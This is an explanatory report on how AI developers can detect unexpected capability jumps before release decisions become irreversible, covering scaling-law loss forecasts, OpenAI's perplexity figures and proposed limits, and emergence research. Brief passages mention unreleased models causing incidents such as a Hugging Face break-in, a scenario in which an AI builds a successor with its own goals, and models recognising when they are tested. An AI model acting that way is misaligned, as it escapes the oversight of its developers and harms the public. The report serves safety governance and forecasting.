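# Detecting capability jumps in frontier AI before deployment decisions become hard to reverse

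## What a capability jump is and when a release decision becomes hard to reverse

A capability jump is a gain in what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do that is larger, or comes earlier, than a forecast stated beforehand. Jumps matter because a company decides what to do with a model based on what it believes the model can do. If the company discovers early that this belief is wrong, it can test further, add safeguards or hold the model back. Later, other people may already have the model, or the model may already have done things that can't be undone.

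The most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are usually called frontier models. Developers build them in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data, which sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it operates. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning it on chosen examples. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, which *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes as learning by trial and error, with rewards for passing tests.

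Developers rely heavily on benchmarks to find out what a model can do. These are standard sets of tasks whose scores can be compared between models and over time. A benchmark stops distinguishing between new models once they all score near the top. Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to draw out a model's abilities. A model may therefore score low because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to elicit it.

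Whether a gain in capability counts as a jump depends on what the developer forecast. A modest gain is a jump if the developer expected none, but a large gain that the developer predicted is not, however alarming it may be. The forecast has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the next model will score between 45 and 51 on this benchmark, with these tools." A forecast that "the next model will be better" is too vague, because it is very unlikely to turn out wrong. A developer that wrote no forecast down can still be surprised, but it can't tell by how much.

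Such forecasts are hard to make because particular abilities may not arrive steadily, even though the average error of a model's text predictions falls fairly steadily as developers add data and computing power. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described this combination, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares it to water freezing or boiling. The comparison makes it plausible that a gradual change can have an abrupt effect, but it doesn't help much to predict when an ability will appear, because nobody knows the equivalent of the freezing point for an ability that no model has yet shown.

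### Four kinds of jump

The word "jump" has at least four meanings. In an invented example, a developer's last two models scored 40 and 44 on a benchmark, and the developer forecasts 48, 52 and 56 for the next three. Suppose also that a model becomes able to carry out some dangerous task at a score of 50.

| What happens | Third model | Fourth model | Fifth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 48 | 52 | 56 |
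| Single step above trend | 58 | 62 | 66 |
| Lasting change of slope | 52 | 60 | 68 |
| Smooth progress across a dangerous level | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| Better elicitation | 48 at first, 58 with new tools | 62 | 66 |

After a single step, progress resumes at its old rate from a higher level, so the developer has to correct its forecasts only once, by ten points. An unusual training run may cause such a step. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's report on how AI developers test for dangerous abilities, lists significant improvements in architecture or algorithms among the signs that a planned run may produce a large advance. A step can also be confined to one ability. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* gives three examples from earlier research. The abrupt appearance of an ability as models grow or train longer is usually called emergence.

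A change of slope looks milder at the start. In the table it adds only four points to the third model, well under half of what the step adds, but by the fifth model it has overtaken the step, and the gap keeps widening. Every date the developer planned using the old rate is now too late. Leading figures at Anthropic and OpenAI made claims of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), dated a drastic acceleration in AI progress to roughly that summer in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a steep acceleration during 2026 in how well the company's models predict text, and attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and computing and a smaller part to automation. Both men were arguing for limits on the pace of development at the time, and a few months of fast progress could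 also be a step rather than a change of slope. Some outside support comes from the safety nonprofit METR, which found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Scores can rise smoothly, exactly as forecast, and still cross a dangerous level, so that the third model cannot do the dangerous task and the fourth can. Whether this counts as a jump depends on what the developer had forecast. If it had written down that the task would become feasible at a score of 50, it expected the danger and should have prepared for it. If it had forecast only the score, it had not predicted when the ability would arrive, and the ability jumped even though the score did not. Such changes are common partly because a long task fails when any one of its steps fails, so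 a small gain in reliability can decide whether the whole task succeeds.

OpenAI's experience with mathematics may be an example. Its staff had tested its models on open problems for more than a year. OpenAI says that when they moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 (the average error of its text predictions, where lower is better), it began producing groundbreaking results one after another. Pachocki presents this as an ability that emerged from progress on a single measure, and he stresses that nobody could have predicted the value at which it would appear. Because that measure had also been improving unusually fast, the episode could count as both a crossed level and a change of slope.

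Finally, a model can gain abilities through better elicitation, which means that someone finds a better way of using it, without necessarily changing its weights. The standard example is chain-of-thought prompting, or telling a model to work through a problem step by step. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists it among techniques that had unlocked new abilities in models after their deployment, and uses the term "capabilities overhang" for abilities a model has before anyone has drawn them out. Pachocki gives a larger example, in which GPT-4 turned out to be good at step-by-step reasoning, prompting the deliberate training that led to today's reasoning models. Gains from elicitation are hard to plan for because they need not coincide with any event in the training schedule. They can come whenever someone has access to the model, including after its release.

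### What each decision leaves open

A lock-in point is the moment after which a decision about a model can be undone only with great difficulty or not at all. Release is the obvious lock-in point, but others come before it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and assigns different safeguards to each. Dividing it further, into six decisions, makes it easier to see what a developer can still undo.

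The earliest decision is to start a training run. Until then, the developer can change anything about the model or decide not to build it. Afterwards, it can still stop the run and delete the result, but it can't recover the computing time and money already spent. Other people can also steal the weights once they exist, and the developer can't reverse a theft. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the risk of theft means abilities that would be especially dangerous in the hands of sophisticated adversaries can pose a risk before any deployment.

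Continuing a training run is also a decision, although it is easy to make by default. During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can return to an earlier one if a later one proves too capable or behaves badly. But returning to a checkpoint does not undo anything the model has already done in the outside world. Mills counts the break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, among the incidents caused by unreleased models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would then have to justify continuing a run instead of doing so by default.

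Internal deployment means the developer's own staff use the model for practical work before any outside release. The developer can withdraw their access within the day, but it cannot so easily undo the model's work, because code the model wrote is in use and experiments it helped design have shaped the next model. The model also has wider access than it did in the laboratory. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese press summary of OpenAI's account, reports that employees can give an internally deployed model more access to the internet, Slack, code and internal systems, and that this raises the risk. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

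*Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and argues that anyone who waits for public release to intervene will probably be too late. It uses the scenario AI 2027 as an illustration. In that scenario, one system automates AI research inside a company and builds a successor with goals of its own. The leaders of the company and the government then defer to the successor, years before anyone is killed. The scenario is not evidence that events will go that way, but the argument depends only on the weaker premise that a model can influence its successors before outsiders have used it. Companies already act on that premise. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, though Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to safeguards during development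 for models at its highest level of risk, whatever its release plans.

In a limited release, the developer gives access to selected outsiders, who may be testers hired to attack the model, trusted partners, or customers with a low cap on use. It knows who they are and can cut them off, but it cannot take back what they have learned or the outputs they have saved. The Frontier Model Forum considers such releases low-risk when the concern is misuse by people with few resources, especially if the developer controls access and trusts the recipients.

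General release opens the model to the public, usually through the developer's own servers, so the developer can still filter requests, tighten limits or switch the model off. But withdrawing the model would disrupt customers who have built products on it, and some harms happen faster than a withdrawal. The Frontier Model Forum observes that being able to modify a deployment quickly helps mainly with risks that escalate continuously, and much less with sudden, severe harm that comes without warning. If use of a model in fraud grows from week to week, the developer has time to notice and react, but a single successful attack on a power grid would do its damage before the developer could respond.

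Of these decisions, publishing the weights is the closest to irreversible. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards. The developer can take the files off its website, but it can't delete copies that others have already downloaded. Published weights are the clearest case of rapid proliferation, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) lists among the main problems in governing frontier models.

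Not every model goes through all six. Mills reports a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. A developer can also put more time between the decisions. According to The Straits Times, by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei (2026) proposed legislation covering several of these decisions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As Mathur describes the plan in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess the risks before they begin training or internal deployment, and regulators could block internal training or deployment as well as a commercial release.

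### Warning time and response time

Detecting a jump is useful only if the developer has enough time to act before the next lock-in point. Warning time is the time from detection to that point. Response time is how long the developer needs after detection to put safeguards in place or change the plan. If response time is longer than warning time, the developer passes the lock-in point knowing about the problem but without having dealt with it.

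Suppose a developer finishes a model and gives its staff access on 5 March. The testing team gets the model the same day and reports on 20 March that it is far better at breaking into computer systems than anyone had forecast. The developer has set general release for 15 April. The safeguards the model now needs, such as a filter on requests and a system for monitoring use, take 42 days to build.

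For internal deployment, the warning came 15 days after the lock-in point. The developer can shut off access the same day, but it must then review whatever the model wrote or touched in those 15 days. For general release, the warning time is 26 days, and the safeguards will be ready on 1 May, 16 days after the planned release date of 15 April. To finish them on time, the developer would have had to detect the jump by 4 March, the day before internal use began and the testing team received the model. No test of the finished model could have met that deadline, but a test of an earlier checkpoint might have.

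The developer can postpone the release, and 26 days is plenty of time to make that decision and tell the people affected. The response time therefore depends on which response the developer is willing to make, and a company that will not move its release date needs far more warning than one that will. Developers may not be willing to delay. Employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Whether a delay is worthwhile is a question about option value, the gain from putting off an irreversible choice until more is known.

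The 15 days of testing in the example are realistic. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Closer tests of models that may be near a level of concern take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if they find something that needs outside experts. This testing reduces the warning time, because the developer has not detected anything until the result is in. The Forum also describes an approach in which a developer installs safeguards strong enough for the whole range of plausible results and continues testing during a limited release. This brings the response time close to zero, but the developer may install safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and the approach's safety depends on how well the developer judges which results are plausible.

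### Surprises that come after release

When outsiders discover a jump in a released model, there is no warning time left for that release. Some of these discoveries are failures of testing. If users get a much better result with tools that were in common use when the developer ran its tests, the developer could have used the same tools. Other jumps could not have been found before release, even with more diligent testing.

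One reason is that people keep inventing ways to use a model. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) points to external tools, new frameworks that let a model act as an agent, and automated prompt-writing, all of which can extend a model's abilities quickly, whereas developers need months to build a new model. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that a model may fall below the threshold on a dangerous-capability test with today's tools, then reach it on the same test with tools released later. Testers can't use tools that don't exist yet, but a safety margin can allow for some of this improvement.

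The number of possible uses is another difficulty. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* argues that whole areas of a model's competence may stay unknown until somebody tries the right input, and any realistic testing team will try far fewer inputs than the public does. Some risks also depend on conditions that a laboratory cannot copy, such as how a model interacts with other systems and organisations once it is in use. Developers can also only test for abilities they have thought of. Pachocki expects the next stretch of progress in pretraining to bring further transformative abilities, but he admits that he cannot name them and that OpenAI may not yet have tests for them.

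Release is therefore both a lock-in point and a source of information. Users have repeatedly gotten more out of models than developers expected, and *Frontier AI Regulation* says developers have learned much of what they know about the outer limits of their models by releasing them gradually to subsets of users. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that a wide gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand it and react. A limited release provides some of this information while the developer can still cut off access. Once the weights are public, users keep making discoveries, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model in response.

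## Forecasting from training loss

Before a training run starts, the developer has no model to test but can forecast with some accuracy how well the model will predict text. Every decision about the model is still open at that point, so if the developer could also use this forecast to predict what the model will be able to do, no other method would give more warning. However, it is hard to predict the abilities that matter from how well a model predicts text.

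Language models read text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To measure the loss, testers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, and average the results over a long text. This average is called the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss. For example, if a model gave probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to the two tokens of a very short text, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 1.04. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 2.83, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Testers use held-out text, which the developer has kept out of the training data, because a model can score well on text it has memorised.

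### How a scaling law works

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. The developer first settles on a recipe, meaning an architecture, a mixture of data and a rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more data. It trains a series of small models with that recipe, giving each more computing power than the last, and measures the final loss of each on the same held-out text. Then it fits a curve of this form:

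L(C) = E + A · C^(−a)

C is the computing power used in training, usually counted in arithmetic operations, and L(C) is the loss the developer should expect at that amount. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing will remove, because even a perfect predictor could not guess every token. A is the size of the removable part when C equals one unit, and the exponent a determines how quickly that part shrinks. If a is 0.1, ten times more computing multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, so about a fifth of it disappears. The developer finds the values of E, A and a that best fit the small models' losses, then puts the computing power of the planned run into the formula to get the forecast.

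The table shows two such fits to four invented small runs. Both are extended to a planned run with a thousand times the computing power of the largest of the four.

| Computing power (smallest run = 1) | E = 0.60, A = 0.80, a = 0.100 | E = 0.50, A = 0.90, a = 0.0848 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.400 | 1.400 |
| 10 | 1.235 | 1.240 |
| 100 | 1.105 | 1.109 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 1.001 |
| 1,000,000 (planned run) | 0.801 | 0.779 |

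The two curves never differ by more than 0.005 across the small runs, so a little measurement noise would prevent the developer from choosing between them. They differ by 0.022 for the planned run, so the forecast needs to be a range. Given these two fits, a final loss of 0.79 would be unsurprising, but 0.74 would be surprisingly low.

The formula also holds only for the training recipe it was fitted to. If the developer improves the architecture or cleans the data, the old formula predicts too high a loss. The developer can detect this by repeating the small runs with the new recipe before committing to the large one, which takes little compute. This check would miss an improvement that works only in large models.

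### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known public example is a forecast described in OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a formula of the same form to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at any partial results, and the forecast was accurate.

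OpenAI also forecast a coding score, using HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems in Python. Pass rates on single problems are erratic and occasionally get worse as models grow. The staff therefore took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem and averaged it over a group of problems. This average followed an approximate power law:

−mean[log(pass rate)] = α · C^(−k)

Here α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models, as A and a are in the formula for loss. The smaller models used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were mostly close, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

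Both forecasts were specific enough to be proved wrong, which makes them better evidence than a trend line drawn afterwards. But the coding forecast covered a gap in computing power one tenth as large as the loss forecast's, and it left out the hardest problems. The method works only on problems that every small model solves at least occasionally, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero. It therefore can't forecast performance on tasks that smaller models never complete, where a capability jump is most worrying.

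### OpenAI's figures since GPT-3.5

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published losses for its models from GPT-3.5 onwards in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says the losses were measured on a fixed snapshot of company code. Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's general ability, which developers then draw out with prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If so, the loss after pretraining should track how much ability there is to draw out. He matches particular losses to what OpenAI's staff saw the models do. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms.

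| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot name |

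A small change in average loss can reflect a large change on the difficult parts of a program. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token rises only from about 40% to 47%. Much of any program is easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or a name that has already appeared several times, and even weak models get those tokens right. Later gains therefore probably come from the tokens that depend on what the program is for.

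In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR worked with Tom Cunningham to measure the 2026 acceleration. They fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's data on 13 models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) treats the chart of these data as evidence against the view that pretraining has run out of gains.

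The new rate leaves much less warning time. A developer with a model at 0.76 would enter Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in less than five months and leave it after little more than six. At the old rate, it would enter the window after 2.7 years and leave it after 3.6. A developer that used the 2022 to 2025 rate to plan safeguards for that window would have them ready years too late.

The chart shows that loss fell unusually fast, but it doesn't show by itself whether this was a jump. It plots loss against dates, so nobody can use it to fit the formula above, which requires the computing power that went into each model. The essay also doesn't compare the results with what OpenAI's staff had predicted, so outsiders can't tell how far loss fell below the company's own forecasts. OpenAI probably expected at least some of the acceleration, since Pachocki attributes most of it to long-term investment.

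### The proposed limits and the replies

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he gave no value for the first limit and no date.

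His main reason is that AI may soon speed up research on pretraining. Given the sudden progress in mathematics, he thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. He also expects models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window to be harder to audit and quicker to recognise when they are being tested. He wants shared rules in place before anyone uses such a model, both for evaluating it and for challenging the safety arguments made for it.

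A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but a developer could stay under it and still build a much more capable model by using its computers more efficiently. Loss reflects such efficiency gains whatever their source. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus raised this problem with compute limits in a personal capacity. Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for a large part of the acceleration.

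*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal. The most useful reply came from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and got 0.819, which Suleyman said was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's model also uses OpenAI's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, so the two companies' figures are directly comparable.

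Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) describes what appears to be the same model and calls it MAI-Base-2. Microsoft pretrained it on 16,000 Nvidia processors in 38 days, and its post-training was still under way in mid-October. A second company was therefore already close to the level at which Pachocki saw new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. A common limit much above 0.8 would come too late for both companies.

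Other developers offered less. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers warned that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. That is true, since a model can predict false statements well if people often write them, but Pachocki proposes perplexity as a measure of general ability and makes no claim about truthfulness. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. He says Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations but has not named a concrete alternative measure. He also acknowledges that securities law may have kept the company silent, because it had recently listed its shares and was in a quiet period until 14 December.

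A limit on loss would work only if developers also agreed on a limit that covers post-training. A company that reached the loss limit could stop pretraining and continue with reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without improving its text predictions. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could include a limit on post-training, but he does not describe one.

The limits are hard to space because the floor, E, is unknown. Pachocki expects each small reduction in loss to bring a larger gain in intelligence as loss approaches E. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 removed 48% of the removable loss, and a further fall to 0.69 would remove 44% of what is left. By this measure, the next step would be nearly as large as the whole fall from GPT-4. If the floor is 0.40, the two figures are 29% and 19%. Limits at equal intervals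 could therefore be too far apart near the floor.

### Does lower loss bring new abilities?

Pachocki chose his descriptions of each level after OpenAI's staff had seen what the models could do. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss values. The prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 is a real forecast, but "transformative capabilities" is so broad that almost any impressive result would seem to confirm it.

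Mowshowitz also questions whether the lower loss caused the breakthrough in mathematics. Loss, post-training and tools all improved over the same years, so loss would correlate with new abilities even if it contributed little to them. A better test would give two base models with different losses the same post-training and compare the results. OpenAI's move to the 0.76 model comes close to this test if little else changed, but Pachocki does not say what else changed.

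A more serious problem is that training loss gave no sign of one of the decade's largest gains in capability, which came between 2023 and 2025. As Mowshowitz reads the chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although they are almost three years apart, and GPT-4.5 has about the same loss as GPT-5.5. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

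Pachocki acknowledges the weakness, writing that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. His account is still consistent with the flat years, because he holds that GPT-4 already had the ability to reason and later training drew it out. But that defence makes loss less useful as a warning, because if abilities can surface years after a model reaches the loss that makes them possible, a developer can't use the loss to predict when they will appear.

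### Could the acceleration be a measurement error?

According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about trends in AI computing, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Testing every model on the same text partly offsets the small sample, because an unusually difficult passage raises all their losses. The larger risk is that the sample represents only one kind of text.

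OpenAI's test text is all code. If the company trained its 2026 models on a larger share of code, they would predict code better without necessarily improving as much at anything else. Pachocki says in a footnote that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. If the loss on novels, legal documents and scientific papers also fell about seven times faster after February 2026, a change in the data mixture would be a poor explanation.

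Models may also have trained on near-copies of the test text, because OpenAI held out a fixed snapshot of code, and code gets copied and revised. Microsoft's result is some evidence against this explanation, since a different company's model reached 0.819 on the same text. But Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, so it is less independent than another developer would be. Its score also doesn't show that the further fall to 0.76 is genuine.

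The dates could also distort the slope. Raschka says the chart places models by release or evaluation date, but a company may finish pretraining a model months earlier. If OpenAI shortened that delay in 2026, the line would look steeper than the actual rate of progress.

The choice of tokeniser affects comparisons between companies as well as comparisons over time, because log-perplexity is an average per token and tokenisers divide the same text differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,200-byte file equally well, each with a total error of 320 in natural-logarithm units. If the first model's tokeniser divides the file into 400 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the second model's tokeniser uses longer tokens and divides the file into 360, its log-perplexity is 0.89. The second model then appears worse by more than half the difference between GPT-4 and the model that solved open mathematical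 problems.

Suleyman suggests using bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total error by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models in the example score 0.385. Companies would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on, and Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set a special case. Mowshowitz argues that figures that can't be compared between companies would be useful in the meantime, because the change in loss from one model to the next within a company matters most at first.

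Even OpenAI's own series may contain a change of tokeniser. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the switch from the cl100k tokeniser, used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. o200k has about twice as many tokens, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict. An uncorrected switch would have raised the losses after GPT-4, which could make the flat years look flatter than they were, but it could not produce a fall that began in 2026, well after the switch.

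### What an unexpected loss can warn of

During a training run, a developer can compare the loss at each checkpoint with the loss it expected. If the loss is higher than expected, the cause is probably a fault in the data, the software or the settings. If it is lower, the developer should first check whether test text has leaked into the training data and whether the loss has also fallen on other held-out texts. If there is no leak and the loss has fallen on the other texts too, the quality of pretraining has jumped, and the developer has detected this before anyone has used the model for practical work.

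Loss is therefore well suited to detecting a single step above the trend or a lasting change of slope, as long as the cause lies in pretraining. Developers can also use it to correct other forecasts. If a developer predicted benchmark scores assuming a final loss of 0.79, and the model is heading for 0.74, those predictions are probably too low. The developer can then begin testing checkpoints earlier, or postpone internal deployment until it has results.

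A loss that matches the forecast is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed. The model could still become good enough to do some dangerous task, and reinforcement learning could then add abilities that the loss doesn't reflect. Even if the loss is lower than forecast, the developer learns only that the model is probably better than planned, not whether it is better at proving theorems or at breaking into computer systems.

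## Forecasting which abilities will appear

A developer that has forecast a model's training loss knows roughly how good the model will be overall, but not which abilities it will have. Forecasting is manageable for abilities that current models have in part, because their scores already form a trend. OpenAI used such a trend to forecast GPT-4's coding performance. Forecasting is harder when every existing model does no better than guessing, because developers can't tell from flat scores when they will start to rise.

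### The dispute over emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that, as a result, nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks among the examples. In a typical graph of an emergent ability, accuracy stays at chance through several model sizes and then rises steeply.

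In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Under exact-match scoring, an answer earns a point only if all of it is right, so a model can get steadily closer to the right answer and still score zero. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted earlier results with continuous scores, such as cross-entropy loss, and found mostly smooth curves. They accepted that some real discontinuities might exist. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by the count of Schaeffer's team, 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, remained emergent.

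Later work found more exceptions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, using accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options. All three improved only after pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found a jump on MMLU when scoring it by probability, and another on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

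A smooth fall in training loss is compatible with real jumps in ability. A model may learn thousands of skills, each abruptly but at different times, and the loss averaged over all of them will still fall smoothly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, that how abilities are scored explains some reported cases of emergence but not others. They consider it an open problem to determine which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

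### Why long tasks become possible suddenly

Schaeffer's argument is most useful for tasks with many steps. If a model completes each step with probability p, the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task, then its chance of completing all n steps is

P = pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task in 8% of its attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 61%, so an improvement of four percentage points per step makes success on the whole task nearly eight times as likely.

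The table follows five invented models, each of which fails half as often per step as the one before.

| Model | Success per step | Success on the 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 8% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 28% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 53% |

A developer that ran the whole task 100 times with each of the first two models would probably record no successes, or perhaps one, and might conclude that the task was far out of reach. If it scored the steps separately, it would see the failure rate per step fall from 20% to 10%. If it assumed that the rate would keep halving, it could predict after the second model that the fifth would complete the whole task about half the time.

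The jump is still real for the person using the model. Somebody who wants a working program, or a complete break-in to a computer network, gains little from a model that reliably gets halfway. Snell and colleagues similarly observe that in many practical and policy settings, the measure that matters may itself be all-or-nothing. A capability threshold for a dangerous task would normally concern the whole task too. The forecast should use the finer score, which the developer then has to convert back into the chance of completing the task.

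Predicting success on a whole task from the average success per step can go badly wrong. Suppose a model always completes 49 of a task's 50 steps and never completes the remaining one. Its average success per step is 98%, and raising that to the 50th power predicts 36% success on the whole task, but the model will fail every time. If it is then trained to do the missing step, or given a tool that does it, its success rate jumps from 0% to 100%. The formula can also underestimate success, because a model that notices and corrects its mistakes can finish a long task despite many failed steps. Developers therefore need separate scores for each kind of step, and evidence of how often the model recovers from errors.

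### Forecasting by fine-tuning

Some tasks have no obvious intermediate score, or have one that also stays flat. For these, Snell and colleagues proposed getting a signal from models that do no better than chance by fine-tuning them on the task. They found that a fine-tuned model starts to show an ability earlier in pretraining than a model given only a few examples in its prompt, and that using more fine-tuning examples makes the ability appear earlier still. The size of this shift can help predict when a model would gain the ability without fine-tuning.

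The researchers describe the starting point with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss and B is the score from guessing. E is the loss at which the ability begins to appear, and A is how fast the score improves after that. Fine-tuning raises E, so that models with a higher loss, meaning weaker ones, show the ability. The researchers call the formula for this shift an emergence law:

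E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. The developer fine-tunes checkpoints on different numbers of examples and fits both formulas jointly to the scores. It then sets D to the few examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the loss at which an ordinary model should gain the ability. As an invented example, suppose α is 1 and the ability begins at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 8,000 examples and 2.1 after fine-tuning on 1,000. Each eightfold reduction in D lowers E by 0.1, so with five examples the ability should begin at a loss of about 1.85.

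Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks, MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). The 3-billion-parameter checkpoints all scored at or near chance, while the larger models gained each ability before the end of training. Using only the small model, the researchers predicted the loss at which each ability would appear to within 0.1 on all four benchmarks. They then removed the later checkpoints to test how early they could have made the prediction. It worked with 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to show the ability had used on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

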